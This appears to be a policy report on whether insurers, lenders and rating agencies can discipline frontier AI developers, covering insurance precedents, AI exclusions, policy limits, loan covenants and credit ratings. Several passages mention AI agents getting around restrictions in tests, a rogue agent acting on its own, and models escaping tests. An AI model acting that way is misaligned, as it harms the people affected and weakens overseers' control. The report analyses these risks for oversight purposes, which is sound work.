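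One reason is that executives choose the policy and pay for it with the shareholders' money. They have little desire to buy supervision of themselves, and an insurer that insisted on it would lose them to a rival. Another reason is that large companies buy this cover in layers. If ten insurers provide $10 million each, the first pays the first $10 million of any loss, and the tenth pays only once the loss passes $90 million. An insurer that spent $1 million on preventing a $100 million fraud would save $10 million for itself and $90 million for the other nine. A developer that wanted $20 billion of cover would also have to buy it from many insurers, so the same problem would arise unless the insurers appointed a joint inspector.

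Baker and Griffith's interviews are good evidence of what insurers did, but they don't show whether insured companies committed more fraud than they would have without insurance, or whether monitoring would have caught it. Insurers also have a much harder time judging an executive's honesty than inspecting a tank.

### Cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward companies for installing them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

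Testing a large company's network takes time and rare skills, so most insurers sent a questionnaire instead and set the premium largely by the company's revenue and industry. A hospital that doubled its security budget could expect to pay about the same as one that had cut it, much as in Michigan's old fund. An insurer that paid for proper tests would have found it hard to compete on price in a fast-growing market. Trout adds that insurers may charge too little for a new kind of cover, both to win customers and to collect data on losses before their rivals do.

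Insurers had poor data on cyberattacks. Companies kept many attacks quiet, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, surged in 2019 and 2020. The surge surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

Lawyers made it harder to learn from the attacks that insurers did know about. After a break-in, the insurer often sends its client to a law firm, which hires the technical investigators. The findings are then more likely to count as confidential legal advice, which victims who sue cannot demand to see. For further protection, some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a report. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may also avoid collecting details of incidents for fear that plaintiffs will obtain them. They cite a 2015 survey in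 which legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breach, slightly more than the cost of detection and investigation. Secrecy can reduce legal costs, but it stops the insurer from warning its other clients how the attackers got in.

Trout views cyber insurers' pricing more favourably. He thinks it has worked reasonably well overall, and notes that a few large insurers now invest in detailed models and in services that prevent losses. His view of pricing is compatible with much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say, because an insurer can cover its costs by charging every hospital a high premium without knowing which hospitals are secure. Neither side has a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois, so the case against cyber insurers is based on their behaviour rather than on a count of break-ins with and without insurance.

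The best reply to the critics is that after the ransomware losses, many insurers refused to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication. This control asks a user for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making such controls standard, though it places this in the 2010s. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of an account being taken over by about 99%.

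It is unknown how much insurers contributed to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Microsoft and Google were turning it on by default for many customers in the same years, and in 2021 a presidential order required it in federal agencies. Insurers also had trouble checking whether clients had installed it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said it learned only after a ransomware attack that the control protected the company's firewall but not its servers. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy over its false answer, but the attack had already happened.

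### What the successes had in common

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition, but comparing fuel-tank and cyber insurance is still useful. Both markets had several competing insurers, so competition alone doesn't prevent insurers from making their clients safer. Fuel-tank insurers could get a tank's age and material from a form, and they had years of leaks to learn from. Cyber insurers also used forms, but they could learn little from the answers about how well a client's defences worked.

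Having few insurers seems to matter more when prevention is expensive or needs coordination. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. He also notes that some scholars think kidnap insurers can keep their cover from encouraging more kidnappings partly because there are so few of them.

The fuel-tank policies were also large relative to the risk. Cover of $1 million was eight times the average cost of cleaning up a leak, which was $125,000. By contrast, the $50 million policies now sold for AI errors would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion accident.

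Frontier AI, like nuclear power, offers insurers a few large clients, but insurers can only partly see what precautions those clients take. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether those clients have the controls they claim. This problem mostly concerns companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. An insurer with access to a developer's logs and test results would see more, but it would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

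The law on who is liable for harm is much less clear for AI than for reactors or fuel tanks. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to report risks and safeguards. But Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) points out that the law does not focus on making developers liable for harm, unlike the bill the governor vetoed a year earlier.

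There is almost no data on large losses from AI. Nuclear insurers also had little data on large losses, but operators had to report thousands of minor faults, and those reports helped inspectors find weak plants before an accident. AI developers could similarly report each time an agent gets around a restriction during a test. This reporting would have to be compulsory or confidential, since a developer that was the only one to publish its failures would look worse than its rivals.

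| Case | Insurers | Limits compared with losses | Can insurers see precautions? | Is liability clear? | Loss data | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel tanks in Michigan | Several, competing | High | Yes | Yes | Plentiful | Leak rate fell by an extra 23% of its starting level |
| Oil wells in Texas | Several, competing | Often low | Partly, from past violations | Yes | Good | Far fewer abandoned wells, mainly because weak firms left |
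| Cars | Many, with a joint institute | Adequate for most crashes | Yes for cars, less so for drivers | Mostly | Plentiful | Safer designs, but some moral hazard among drivers |
| Nuclear power | One liability pool and one main mutual | High, except for the worst accidents | Yes, with engineers on site | Yes | Few accidents, many reported faults | Much safer plants; insurers' share of the credit unknown |
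| Directors and officers | Many, in layers | Low for each insurer | Poorly | Often disputed | Moderate | Almost no monitoring |
| Cyber | Many, competing | Low for catastrophes | Partly | Often disputed | Poor and soon outdated | Little effect through prices, perhaps some through required controls |
| Frontier AI | Few specialists so far | Very low for catastrophes | Partly, if the developer gives access | No | Very poor | Too early to tell |

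## What cover can frontier AI developers buy today?

Frontier developers buy much the same policies as other large companies. General liability insurance pays for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Cyber insurance pays after a computer break-in, and errors-and-omissions insurance pays when a customer loses money through the company's bad work. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover an accident with an AI model depends on wording that insurers wrote for other kinds of accidents.

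The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how that wording might apply. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, the victim of such an attack is more likely to be covered than the developer. A typical cyber policy pays for unauthorised access whether a person or a program broke in. But a developer's own cyber policy will not automatically pay for damage that its agent does to another company. It might pay if it covers "system failure", but that is hard to establish when the agent acted on its own outside the developer's systems. Errors-and-omissions cover generally requires a wrongful act by the developer, so it might not pay if a court held the developer strictly liable for an accident that was nobody's fault. CSIS adds that cover under some policies depends on the meaning of "user". If the word includes only employees and contractors, the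 insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

OpenAI also has cover specifically for new AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of this cover. CSIS treats this as the most concrete figure for any frontier developer.

### Silent cover

Insurers call a policy "silent" if it neither promises to pay for AI losses nor rules them out. A July 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent policies and largely unpriced. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the study. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports the study's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage. The wider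 cost could run into trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors left the industry.

The press accounts give no calculation for either number, and the 90% would be difficult to calculate because an insurer that never asked its clients about AI has no record of how much AI risk it carries. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Hindustan Times attributes the same 90% figure to Aon, so the study's figure and the broker's may come from a single estimate. Most of the exposure is plausibly silent, since most policies are older than the risk, but the exact share deserves little weight.

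AIUC sells the insurance that would fill the gap, and Aon earns money by arranging such policies. The developers have an interest too, because customers are more likely to buy a model if they can insure against its mistakes. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani told the Financial Times that legal liabilities had held back wider use of AI at larger companies. PYMNTS reports that unnamed industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

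Claims so far give the critics some support. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a November report by Allianz Commercial, which is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. These include car accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could cost the industry about $100 million, a thousandth of the cost of AIUC's catastrophe. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses. Allianz, which also sells insurance, argues that the true total is higher because insurers record many AI losses under older headings such as cyber.

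An MIT database recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. But the insurance economist Martin Eling cautions that such counts also grow because more people use AI and report its failures (his study is summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). The critics therefore have a good case on ordinary claims. Those claims are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, since both sides would expect a few years without one.

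### The exclusions

Some insurers have tried to end silent cover. The large American insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's clause would remove cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse to pay because a claimant had blamed AI, even if no AI was involved. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option for later.

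In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains the three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, so the policy would still pay if a chatbot's bad instructions injured someone. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage caused by the company's products or finished work.

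These forms might matter little to a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements, but for a company whose main product is generative AI, the broadest one would remove most of the cover a general liability policy is meant to provide.

Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. Insurers file their wording state by state, often through several subsidiaries, and AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. The figures therefore show how quickly insurers could withdraw cover, but not how many have added the exclusions to their policies. Stewarts found in December that exclusions for AI attacks were still not widespread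 in cyber policies.

An insurer can also cover AI-related losses but cap how much it pays for them. A company with $100 million of cyber cover might be able to use only $5 million of it for those losses.

A grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, sets 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover any given risk. A cyber policy, for example, isn't expected to cover injuries to workers.

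Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, and in October it was still considering whether to introduce them. That month Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to leave insurers that did so. Marsh negotiates for insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously.

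### The new products and what they test

A small group of insurers now sells policies that name AI explicitly. Most are for businesses that use AI.

| Insurer | Mainly for | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | Companies that sell or use a particular AI tool | The tool performing worse than agreed |
| Armilla | Businesses that use AI | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation |
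| Testudo | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits over that use |
| AIUC | Companies that sell or run AI agents | Harm that the agents do to customers |
| AXA XL | Companies that build or run their own generative models | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act |

Munich Re and the client agree on a performance target for a specific tool, and the policy pays if the tool misses it. Suppose a mortgage-screening tool wrongly rejects 2% of sound applicants during testing, and the agreed limit is 3%. If the actual rate is 5%, Munich Re pays. This works because the tool handles thousands of similar cases, so both sides can measure how often it errs.

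An insurer can learn very little about rare disasters from the same method. If a model gets through 10,000 trials without a dangerous action, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could still act dangerously up to about 300 times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the insurer would need about three million clean trials that resemble real use.

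Testudo compiles data on lawsuits, which should help it price cover for complaints that are already common, such as copyright claims. The data is less useful for pricing cover for harm that nobody has yet sued over.

AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check whether a company has the required controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it should not. They repeat these tests at least every quarter, which suits products that change often. AIUC-1 covers more than error rates, but it applies to agents that companies offer to customers. It was not designed to establish whether a developer's unreleased models could escape from a test, or whether a thief could copy the developer's model weights.

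Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it sells policies and sets their terms while insurers, here Chaucer and Axis, pay the claims. Such agents usually earn commission on the premiums, so they have less to lose from a poor inspection than the insurers do. The insurers must therefore check that the agent inspects properly, which adds to the cost of delegation.

The wording of the new policies can also leave out the most dangerous systems. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. An experimental model that only staff use would probably not be on the schedule. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so a strict reading of this exclusion could remove the cover altogether.

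AXA XL's policy is the closest fit for a developer, but it mainly covers risks related to data, copyright and regulation. None of the products in the table appears to offer serious cover for a frontier developer's catastrophic risks. To offer it, an insurer would first need access to the models. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate the most capable models because developers restrict their release and because the best models now score near the top of the public tests.

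### Limits and exposure

Armilla offers up to $25 million per client, and Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million. A developer would need 30 policies of $50 million to cover a loss the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and 400 to reach Trout's $20 billion ceiling for commercial cover. The next table compares OpenAI's reported cover with several possible losses, on the generous assumption that the policy would apply to all of them.

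| Loss | Size | Share that $300 million would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| The accident in the earlier safety-team example | $10 billion | 3% |
| Trout's ceiling for commercial cover | $20 billion | 1.5% |
| AIUC's catastrophe | $100 billion | 0.3% |

Neither a shortage of money in insurance nor a lack of interest from developers explains the gap between $300 million and $20 billion. CSIS points out that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or cargo. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo sells AI insurance, so he benefits if cover seems scarce, but OpenAI's reported limit is consistent with what he says.

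Insurers' main fear is that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $50 million policy and also sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses that use the developer's model. A single fault in the model could cost the insurer $50 million on the developer's policy and up to $10 billion on the others, so cutting the developer's limit would hardly reduce the total.

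The second difficulty is that AI losses vary too much for an average to be useful. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid after its chatbot invented a discount with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Eling therefore recommends narrow cover and cautious limits. He thinks insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but would struggle to cover a failure that hits many organisations at once.

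Anthropic tells investors much the same. Besides warning about the capacity of the whole industry, it describes the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" in its registration statement. It adds, in a passage the National Law Review quotes, that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". A company selling shares has good reason to list every danger, because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's insurance did not pay part of the copyright settlement, which is stronger evidence. Sellers also notes two disclosures that point to growing exposure. Anthropic has promised some indemnities without a cap, and its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive.

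### Paying for accidents themselves

A developer can leave a risk uninsured and pay for accidents itself. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $50 million policy would add less than 0.04% to that amount. CSIS reports that the company has also considered using investors' money for future settlements.

A more formal option is a captive insurer, which covers only the company that owns it. The developer pays its captive a premium and the captive pays the claims, so the money stays in the group unless there is an accident. CSIS calls this a partition of the balance sheet rather than a source of new cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting them up.

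A captive insurer is a weak monitor because its owner appoints its managers and can overrule them if they demand a delay before a release. It could still be useful for estimating what accidents are likely to cost each year and charging the teams that create the risk. That would put the expected cost of a rare disaster into the annual budget, as a risk-based premium does.

Captives often buy cover from reinsurers, which can bring in an outsider with money to lose. If a captive paid the first $500 million of any loss and a reinsurer paid the next $500 million, the reinsurer would have good reason to inspect the developer. But the reinsurer would worry about correlated claims as much as any other insurer, so it might not offer that much cover.

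### How much leverage do insurers have now?

The premium gives an insurer very little influence over a frontier developer. Suppose Anthropic paid 5% of the limit, or $15 million a year, for $300 million of cover. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. The premium would equal about two hours of revenue. A 50% discount for better safety would save the company about one hour's revenue, and no developer would delay a release by a week for that.

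Refusing to insure a developer is a stronger threat if large customers require their suppliers to hold the policy. The threat works only if other insurers also refuse, and if insurers will cover the developer again once it improves. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so neither can regain cover by taking more care. CSIS describes this as regulating by withdrawal. Some insurers set conditions instead. Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how clients manage AI before offering cover, and QBE will pay fines under the EU's AI Act only if the client has followed the Act's governance rules. These conditions mostly apply to businesses that use AI.

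Directors' and officers' insurance could give insurers more influence because it protects executives' own money. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that it could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. If staff report a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny the executives cover. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from reporting it in writing.

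The insurers with the most to lose from an unsafe model may be the ones that cover its users. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. If a customer that pays $2 million a year suffers a $500 million loss, it can usually recover no more than $2 million from OpenAI. If the customer's insurance policy is silent on AI, its insurer may have to pay much of the rest.

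That insurer has good reason to want the model inspected, but no contract with OpenAI that would give it access. It could ask its client to demand an inspection, but CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. A group of insurers might do better by hiring one inspector and making its approval a condition of cover for all their clients, since the developer would then risk losing many customers at once. But if the insurers exclude AI losses from their policies, the customers will bear those losses and the insurers will have no financial reason to inspect the developer.

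## Can lenders, rating agencies and share underwriters discipline developers?

Lenders have far more money at stake in frontier AI than insurers do. OpenAI's reported insurance for new AI risks pays up to $300 million, while a single deal in October 2026 to buy chips for Anthropic came to $63 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). How much lenders care about safety depends on how much money they would lose in an accident.

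### What a lender can lose

A lender owed $5 billion gets no more than that, however well the borrower does. Suppose a developer can either test a new model for another six months or release it now. With more testing, the company will be worth $20 billion. An early release has a 45% chance of making it worth $40 billion and a 55% chance of leaving it worth $1 billion.

| Expected value | More testing | Early release |
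| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | $20 billion | $18.55 billion |
| Lender's share | $5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Shareholders' share | $15 billion | $15.75 billion |

Releasing early lowers the value of the company as a whole, but shareholders prefer it because the lender bears much of the loss if the release goes wrong. So a lender has reason to oppose some gambles that shareholders would approve.

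A lender can lose no more than its loan, though, and it loses money only from harm that the borrower has to pay for. Suppose the developer in the earlier example also owes a bank $1 billion. The developer has $4 billion in assets and could halve its 0.4% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by hiring a safety team. After an accident, the bank and the victims would have claims of $11 billion on $4 billion of assets, and the bank would lose about $636 million. Lowering the yearly chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points would save the bank about $1.3 million a year on average. The bank could still require the team as a condition of the loan, since the developer would pay for it, but a rival bank could win the loan by not requiring one.

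Security, the right to seize particular assets if the borrower doesn't pay, removes even this interest. If the bank can seize chips worth $1 billion, it loses nothing in the accident. The victims then divide $3 billion instead of about $3.6 billion, so they bear the loss the bank avoided. A guarantee from a larger company protects the bank just as well, but it gives the guarantor something to lose and so a reason to inspect the developer.

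Lenders have no more reason than shareholders to consider the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's bonds would do no better than its shares.

### From due diligence to refinancing

Before lending, a bank checks the borrower's accounts, contracts and lawsuits, a process called due diligence. It can refuse to lend if the borrower won't answer its questions. In June 2026 Anthropic resisted giving detailed financial information to lenders considering $4.6 billion of notes backed only by its credit, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Some lenders declined, but the deal went ahead with others. If lenders cannot get a developer's accounts, they are unlikely to get its test logs.

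Covenants can set financial limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to profit, or restrict conduct, for example by forbidding the sale of important assets. A safety covenant could require the developer to report any agent that escapes from a test, or to keep an outside auditor with access to its systems. Loan agreements usually already require regular accounts and prompt notice of serious lawsuits, so a duty to report safety incidents would be a modest addition.

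When a borrower breaks a loan covenant, the lender rarely demands all its money back. It usually grants a waiver in exchange for a fee, a higher interest rate or new restrictions. The lender can therefore influence a borrower well before the borrower runs out of money, but only if the borrower cannot easily repay the loan. Anthropic has enough cash to repay any bank that tried to delay a release.

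Lenders can also tie a loan's interest rate to the borrower's conduct. Some companies have loans whose rate moves with their carbon emissions or injury rate, though often by 0.05 percentage points or less. On $15 billion of borrowing, 0.05 points would be $7.5 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about an hour.

Finally, a lender can refuse to renew a loan when it falls due. Short loans give the lender this chance more often, but they also push the borrower to show revenue quickly, which gives it a reason to release models sooner.

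### What lenders have changed elsewhere

Lenders do use these powers. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi studied the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant. After a breach, companies invested less, made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debts, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to replace their chief executive. Their profits and share prices then improved on average.

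A company in trouble might have done all this without its bank's intervention. To test this, Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts, in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), compared companies just over a covenant limit with companies just inside it, whose finances were almost the same. Investment fell by about 13% after a breach, so the lenders' intervention itself seems to have reduced investment.

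The lenders in these studies wanted repayment, and the steps a company takes to repay its debts can make it less safe. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workers' injury rates rose as a company's debt increased and as its cash flow fell. A bank that made a struggling developer cut costs might also make it less safe, because the developer could cut its safety team, which brings in no revenue.

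For a time, American pollution law gave lenders a direct financial stake in the harm their borrowers did to others. In 1990 a federal appeals court held in United States v. Fleet Factors that a secured lender could owe cleanup costs if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste. The American Bankers Association soon surveyed community banks. More than 60% said they had turned down borrowers over possible environmental liability, and almost half said they had stopped lending to certain industries. The association was lobbying against the rule, so it had reason to emphasize the rule's harmful effects.

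The ruling also discouraged banks from supervising their borrowers, since a bank that did so closely was more likely to be liable. Congress changed this in 1996, and a lender can now generally monitor a borrower and enforce environmental covenants without becoming liable for its cleanup costs. A law that made lenders to AI developers liable would need either a similar protection for lenders that monitor or a rule that made lenders liable whether or not they monitored.

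Loan refusals don't prove that factories became cleaner. Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured pollution directly in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), though they studied parent companies instead of banks. A 1998 Supreme Court decision had made it harder to charge some parent companies for their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Plants affected by the decision increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to other plants, apparently because they spent less on pollution control. This is decent evidence that financiers of a dangerous business act differently when they share its liabilities, at least if they also control it.

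Rohan Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) raises a theoretical objection. A liable lender charges more interest, and the owners pay it only if no accident bankrupts them, so they have less to gain from avoiding one. I don't think this matters much for rare disasters. On the earlier figures, a lender liable for the full $10 billion would charge about $40 million a year more, which would reduce the owners' yearly gain from the safety team by only $80,000. The greater danger is that banks would stop lending, as they did after 1990.

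### How frontier developers borrow

Anthropic relies mainly on shareholders for funding. It raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. These shareholders will have little control over the company. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

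Anthropic also has large debts and the right to borrow much more. Separate companies do most of the borrowing for its chips, which they buy and rent to Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Amount | Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank credit line | Up to $15 billion | The banks, though they hold security |
| Convertible notes | $6.2 billion in June 2026 | Amazon |
| Further convertible notes, if Anthropic wants them | Up to $77 billion | Amazon, Broadcom and Google |
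| First chip deal, "Big Sky" | $35 billion | Mostly Broadcom |
| Second chip deal, "North Star" | $63 billion | Broadcom, and junior lenders for $18 billion |

Most of these figures come from The Business Times, but the split of the second chip deal comes from CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*, a less reliable source.

Holders of convertible notes can exchange them for shares, so they benefit from Anthropic's success and are less cautious than ordinary lenders. Broadcom's guarantees make the senior chip lenders almost indifferent to how Anthropic behaves. Interest rates on the first deal reflected those guarantees. According to Semafor's *View*, the guaranteed debt was to pay 4.75% to 5%, close to what Broadcom itself pays to borrow, while the lenders without a guarantee were discussing 8.75% to 9%. On $31 billion, that four-point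 difference is about $1.2 billion a year.

Broadcom therefore has the strongest reason of any creditor to ask how Anthropic manages its risks. But it also supplies the chips, so it profits when Anthropic expands quickly and may welcome growth that would be fast enough to worry a bank.

OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Bank of America became one of its largest lenders in July 2026 by giving it a $520 million credit line, according to The Spokesman-Review's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Much bigger sums depend on OpenAI indirectly. Nvidia may guarantee a $250 billion loan for a data-centre campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, has $638 billion of contracts, about half of them with OpenAI.

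SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, borrowed $10 billion against its stake. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that an earlier version of the loan had stalled until SoftBank offered a corporate guarantee. According to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*, SoftBank must put up cash or repay early if OpenAI's shares lose much of their value. An accident that frightened investors could trigger this requirement within days, long before any court decided who was to blame. The pressure would fall on SoftBank, which might then push OpenAI to be more careful, or to do whatever would raise the share price.

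Google DeepMind can rely on its parent, Alphabet, for funding, and Alphabet's lenders expect to be repaid from its advertising profits. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which sold $25 billion of bonds soon after its share sale in June.

Press accounts of these loans and coverage of Anthropic's prospectus and its exhibits up to late November 2026 mention no safety covenant, safety-linked interest rate or lender's question about AI safety. The reported conditions are financial. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the interest on Anthropic's credit line depends on its credit rating and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The full contracts may contain safety terms that journalists did not report, and ordinary clauses about lawsuits and compliance with the law would cover some accidents. But a lender that had won real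 influence over how a developer releases its models would have had good reason to tell investors, and none has done so.

### What a credit rating measures

Credit ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". A rating measures only the risk of default, so harm to other people affects it only if the harm threatens repayment, for example through damages, fines or lost customers.

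KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, in June 2026. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*, KBRA had only limited figures, such as revenue and internal forecasts, so its analysts used a scoring system instead of a full financial model. By late November, bond-fund managers expected the three big agencies to give a similar rating, mainly because of Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly $70 billion of which is due within a year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*, 2026).

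Published rating criteria and explanations contain little about safety. KBRA's list of what matters for loans backed by AI chips includes power costs, how soon the hardware becomes outdated, and whether another company could take over from the operator. If a new tenant could rent the chips, the lender could be repaid even if an accident destroyed the developer. When Standard & Poor's cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, it called OpenAI a "key credit risk" because it worried that Oracle might be left with empty data centres (The Decoder, *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*).

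Moody's came closer with SpaceX. It said that heavy investment in AI and data centres brought "heightened operational, regulatory, and ESG [environmental, social and governance] risks" (quoted in Cloonan, *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*). But Moody's was writing about construction and on-site power generation, and it did not mention what the models might do.

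By their own logic, rating agencies should count the risk of a catastrophic accident. In Standard & Poor's long-run figures, roughly 0.15% of companies rated BBB default within a year, compared with about 0.6% of those rated BB, which is below investment grade. Adding the 0.4% yearly chance of a ruinous accident from the earlier example to an ordinary BBB company's risk gives 0.55%, close to the BB rate. So a developer that could not survive such an accident would not deserve an investment-grade rating, however good its accounts were. The agencies have no record of AI disasters to estimate that 0.4% from, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

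If they did include it, developers would take notice. An investment-grade rating would give Anthropic access to an $8.6 trillion bond market, compared with $1.7 trillion for junk bonds, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. On $100 billion of bonds, each percentage point of interest would cost the company $1 billion a year. By comparison, an insurer that halved a $15 million premium would save a developer only $7.5 million.

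Anthropic's credit rating would also affect its banks' interest in safety. If two of the three big agencies rate the company investment grade, the banks will give up the collateral that secures its $15 billion credit line. They would then lose more in a ruinous accident, but the rating would also make them less worried about losses.

Rating agencies are under pressure to give generous ratings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which advise both Anthropic and OpenAI on their share sales, were "lobbying" for investment-grade ratings. Competition between agencies has made them less resistant to such pressure before, but investors expected a junk rating in November, which suggests that the lobbying had not yet worked.

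### What underwriting banks must check

The banks that sell a company's shares to the public have a legal duty that ordinary lenders lack. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but an underwriting bank can escape liability if it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. For parts that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, the bank generally needs only to have had no reason for doubt.

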